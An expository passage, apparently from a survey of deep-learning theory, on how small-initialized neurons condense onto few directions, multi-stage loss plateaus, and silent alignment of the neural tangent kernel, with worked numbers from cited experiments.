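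In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 50 neurons on 80 points with five-dimensional inputs. The target was a sum of sine waves, and the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.005. After 100 steps they computed the overlap between every pair of neurons. The neurons lay along one line with tanh, two with z·tanh(z) and three with z²·tanh(z). Each line counts as two opposite directions, so they conjecture that there are at most 2p directions, where p is the order of the activation's first nonzero derivative at zero (1, 2 and 3 for these activations).

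The limit holds for p = 1 because a tiny tanh neuron is almost linear, so gradient descent pushes every neuron along the same vector, the average of y·x, with a sign that depends on the output weight. Zhou and colleagues prove the limit for this case, and for any p when the layer has a one-dimensional input and a bias. In the second case, the possible directions are the roots of a polynomial of degree p, which has at most p roots.

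The argument also extends to p = 2 in any dimension. The correlation of a small neuron with the target is proportional to a·wᵀMw, where M is the average of y·xxᵀ. Neurons with a positive output weight turn towards the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and neurons with a negative output weight turn towards the eigenvector with the smallest. The neurons therefore align along at most two lines, unless eigenvalues tie.

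The conjecture fails for p = 3. One counterexample has Gaussian inputs, a target that is a sum of ten perpendicular h₃ features, and the activation z²·tanh(z). For a small neuron with a positive output weight, the correlation is proportional to m₁³ + … + m₁₀³, where mᵢ is its overlap with the i-th feature. Each of the ten feature directions is a local maximum, so small neurons can settle on ten lines instead of three. The number of lines therefore depends on the data as well as the activation.

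Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in deeper networks. They trained a six-layer network with skip connections and a different activation in each of its five hidden layers. Neurons in the first layer, with multiplicity 3, gathered on three lines, those in the second, with multiplicity 2, on two, and those in each of the other three layers on one. They also attached layers with small starting weights to the convolutional part of ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With tanh, the 1,024 neurons in the first of these layers gathered on one line after 20 passes through the data, and the network performed about as well as one with ordinary starting weights.

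The convolutional part had ordinary starting weights, so this experiment shows condensation only in the layers that started small. The maps also don't show the norms. In the 50-neuron experiment, the tanh network was trained using Adam with a step size of 0.001, so each weight could move by about 0.1, or 20 times its typical starting size, in 100 steps. A neuron on a shared line may already have grown a lot by then.

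### Loss curves with more than one plateau

Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, follow two-layer networks with tanh-like activations past this first stage. The loss stays flat, falls, then levels off again. They assume that the d input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the average of y·x is a unit vector e. The starting weights have standard deviation m^(−α), with α above ½.

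While the weights are small, each neuron's component along e grows like eᵗ and its sideways component stays fixed. Let K be the strength of the linear function along e that the network has learned so far. It follows

dK/dt ≈ 2K(1 − K),

so it rises along an S-shaped curve to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that for wide networks the first drop in the loss ends at about

(α − ½)·log m.

For 1,000 neurons, this is 3.5 when α = 1 and 6.9 when α = 1.5. In the experiments, the time grew linearly with log m, even at widths near 1,000.

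We can use their equations to check the order for a typical neuron, taking e as the reference direction and the norm on the second plateau as the final one. With 1,000 neurons and 10 input dimensions, the times are:

| Starting standard deviation | Turning time | Growing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (α = 1) | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.00003 (α = 1.5) | 3.4 | 6.7 |

With an initial standard deviation of 0.001, the norm settles before the direction. The 1,000 neurons fit the target together, so each hidden weight vector only has to grow to a norm of about 0.03, and it starts at about a tenth of that. In a wide network, we should therefore compare the starting norm with one neuron's share of the target, not with the whole target.

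On the second plateau, the network has learned the linear part of the target and the remaining gradient is weak. Chen and colleagues prove that this plateau lasts much longer than the first two stages combined. They argue heuristically that it ends when the curvature of tanh starts to matter and the two layers stop growing in step. In their experiments, the ratio of the layers' total norms stayed near 1 for a while and then moved away. The distributions of |a| and ‖w‖ became nearly identical during the first drop. Neither measurement includes direction, so the evidence that the neurons turned comes from the theorem.

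*On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) finds that condensation works differently in three-layer networks than in two-layer ones. Its analysis involves a blow-up, like the one in the small-weight equations for homogeneity degrees above 2.

### Silent alignment

If the neurons turn while the network's output f is still negligible, the network should learn its features before the loss falls. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment. They measure it through the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all the weights. The kernel describes how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Its shape depends on the directions and relative sizes of the neurons, and its scale grows with their norms.

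The clearest case is a two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx with the target s⟨β, x⟩, where β is a unit vector. The data are whitened, which means transformed so that the inputs vary equally in every direction. In a time of order 1/s, the kernel takes the form

K(x, x′) = u²·(⟨x, x′⟩ + ⟨β, x⟩⟨β, x′⟩).

After that, only the scale u² = ‖a‖² changes. It follows a logistic curve from its small starting value u₀² and reaches half its final value at time log(s/u₀²)/(2s), approximately. For s = 1, this is 4.6 if u₀ = 0.01 and 9.2 if u₀ = 0.0001. By this stage W is close to aβᵀ, so every neuron that contributes much points along β or −β. In this network, we can therefore learn about individual neurons from the kernel result.

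For ReLU networks the evidence is experimental. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, and tracked the alignment

yᵀKy/(‖K‖·‖y‖²),

where K is now the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training images, ‖K‖ is the root of the sum of its squared entries, and y is the list of labels. The alignment levelled off at about time 50, whereas the loss and the kernel's scale began to change only at about time 300. A prediction method that used only the final kernel closely matched the trained network on new images, and one that used the initial kernel did not. The alignment also settled before the kernel grew in a Wide-ResNet, a larger image network, trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images.

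The alignment may stay well below 1. In the linear network, if the whitened inputs span r dimensions, it rises from about 1/√r to 2/√(r + 3), or from 0.10 to 0.20 when r = 100. The time at which the alignment levels off matters more than the value it reaches.

The gap between the two times narrows with more layers. For a linear network of depth L ≥ 3 and starting scale σ, both times grow like σ^(−(L−2)), consistent with the fixed ratio we found for homogeneity degrees above 2. Alignment still came first in simulations with three layers, but the threshold for alignment was a similarity of ½ between two matrices, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees for a single direction.

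The condition is stricter for networks with several outputs, because the weakest part of the target has to align before the strongest part grows. If their strengths are 0.1 and 1, log(1/u₀²) must be much larger than 10 in a two-layer linear network, so u₀ must be far below 0.007.

Silent alignment fails when the inputs are unevenly spread. The first layer of a linear network then has to turn twice, like Chistikov and colleagues' ReLU neurons. It turns towards Σβ early in training, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ, and then towards β while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues tested this with ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they whitened to different degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the alignment kept changing as the loss fell, and the worse the final kernel predicted the network's output. The final kernel still predicted the output much better than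 the initial kernel did.

A good prediction from the final kernel does not prove that alignment was silent. In the linear case, the final kernel gives the right function even for unwhitened data, where the network aligned late. In a ReLU network, the kernel can also change shape without any neuron changing direction, because some neurons grow before others.

### From small starts to ordinary training

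None of these condensation or silent-alignment studies reports a turning time and a growing time for each neuron. Kumar and Haupt tracked individual angles and norms in their 20-neuron example, but their run ended before the neurons had grown. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for early alignment than for a particular gap between the two times.

Condensation at the end of training is even weaker evidence that neurons settle on a direction before their norms grow. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) lists dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, as another mechanism behind condensation. Neurons that share a direction at the end may therefore have aligned only after their norms had grown.

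Most of the runs also start from deliberately small weights, unlike standard initialization schemes. Luo and colleagues place the LeCun and He initializations in the lazy regime and the Xavier initialization exactly on the boundary. They found strong condensation in a different regime, so their results give no reason to expect it in a very wide two-layer ReLU network with a standard initialization.
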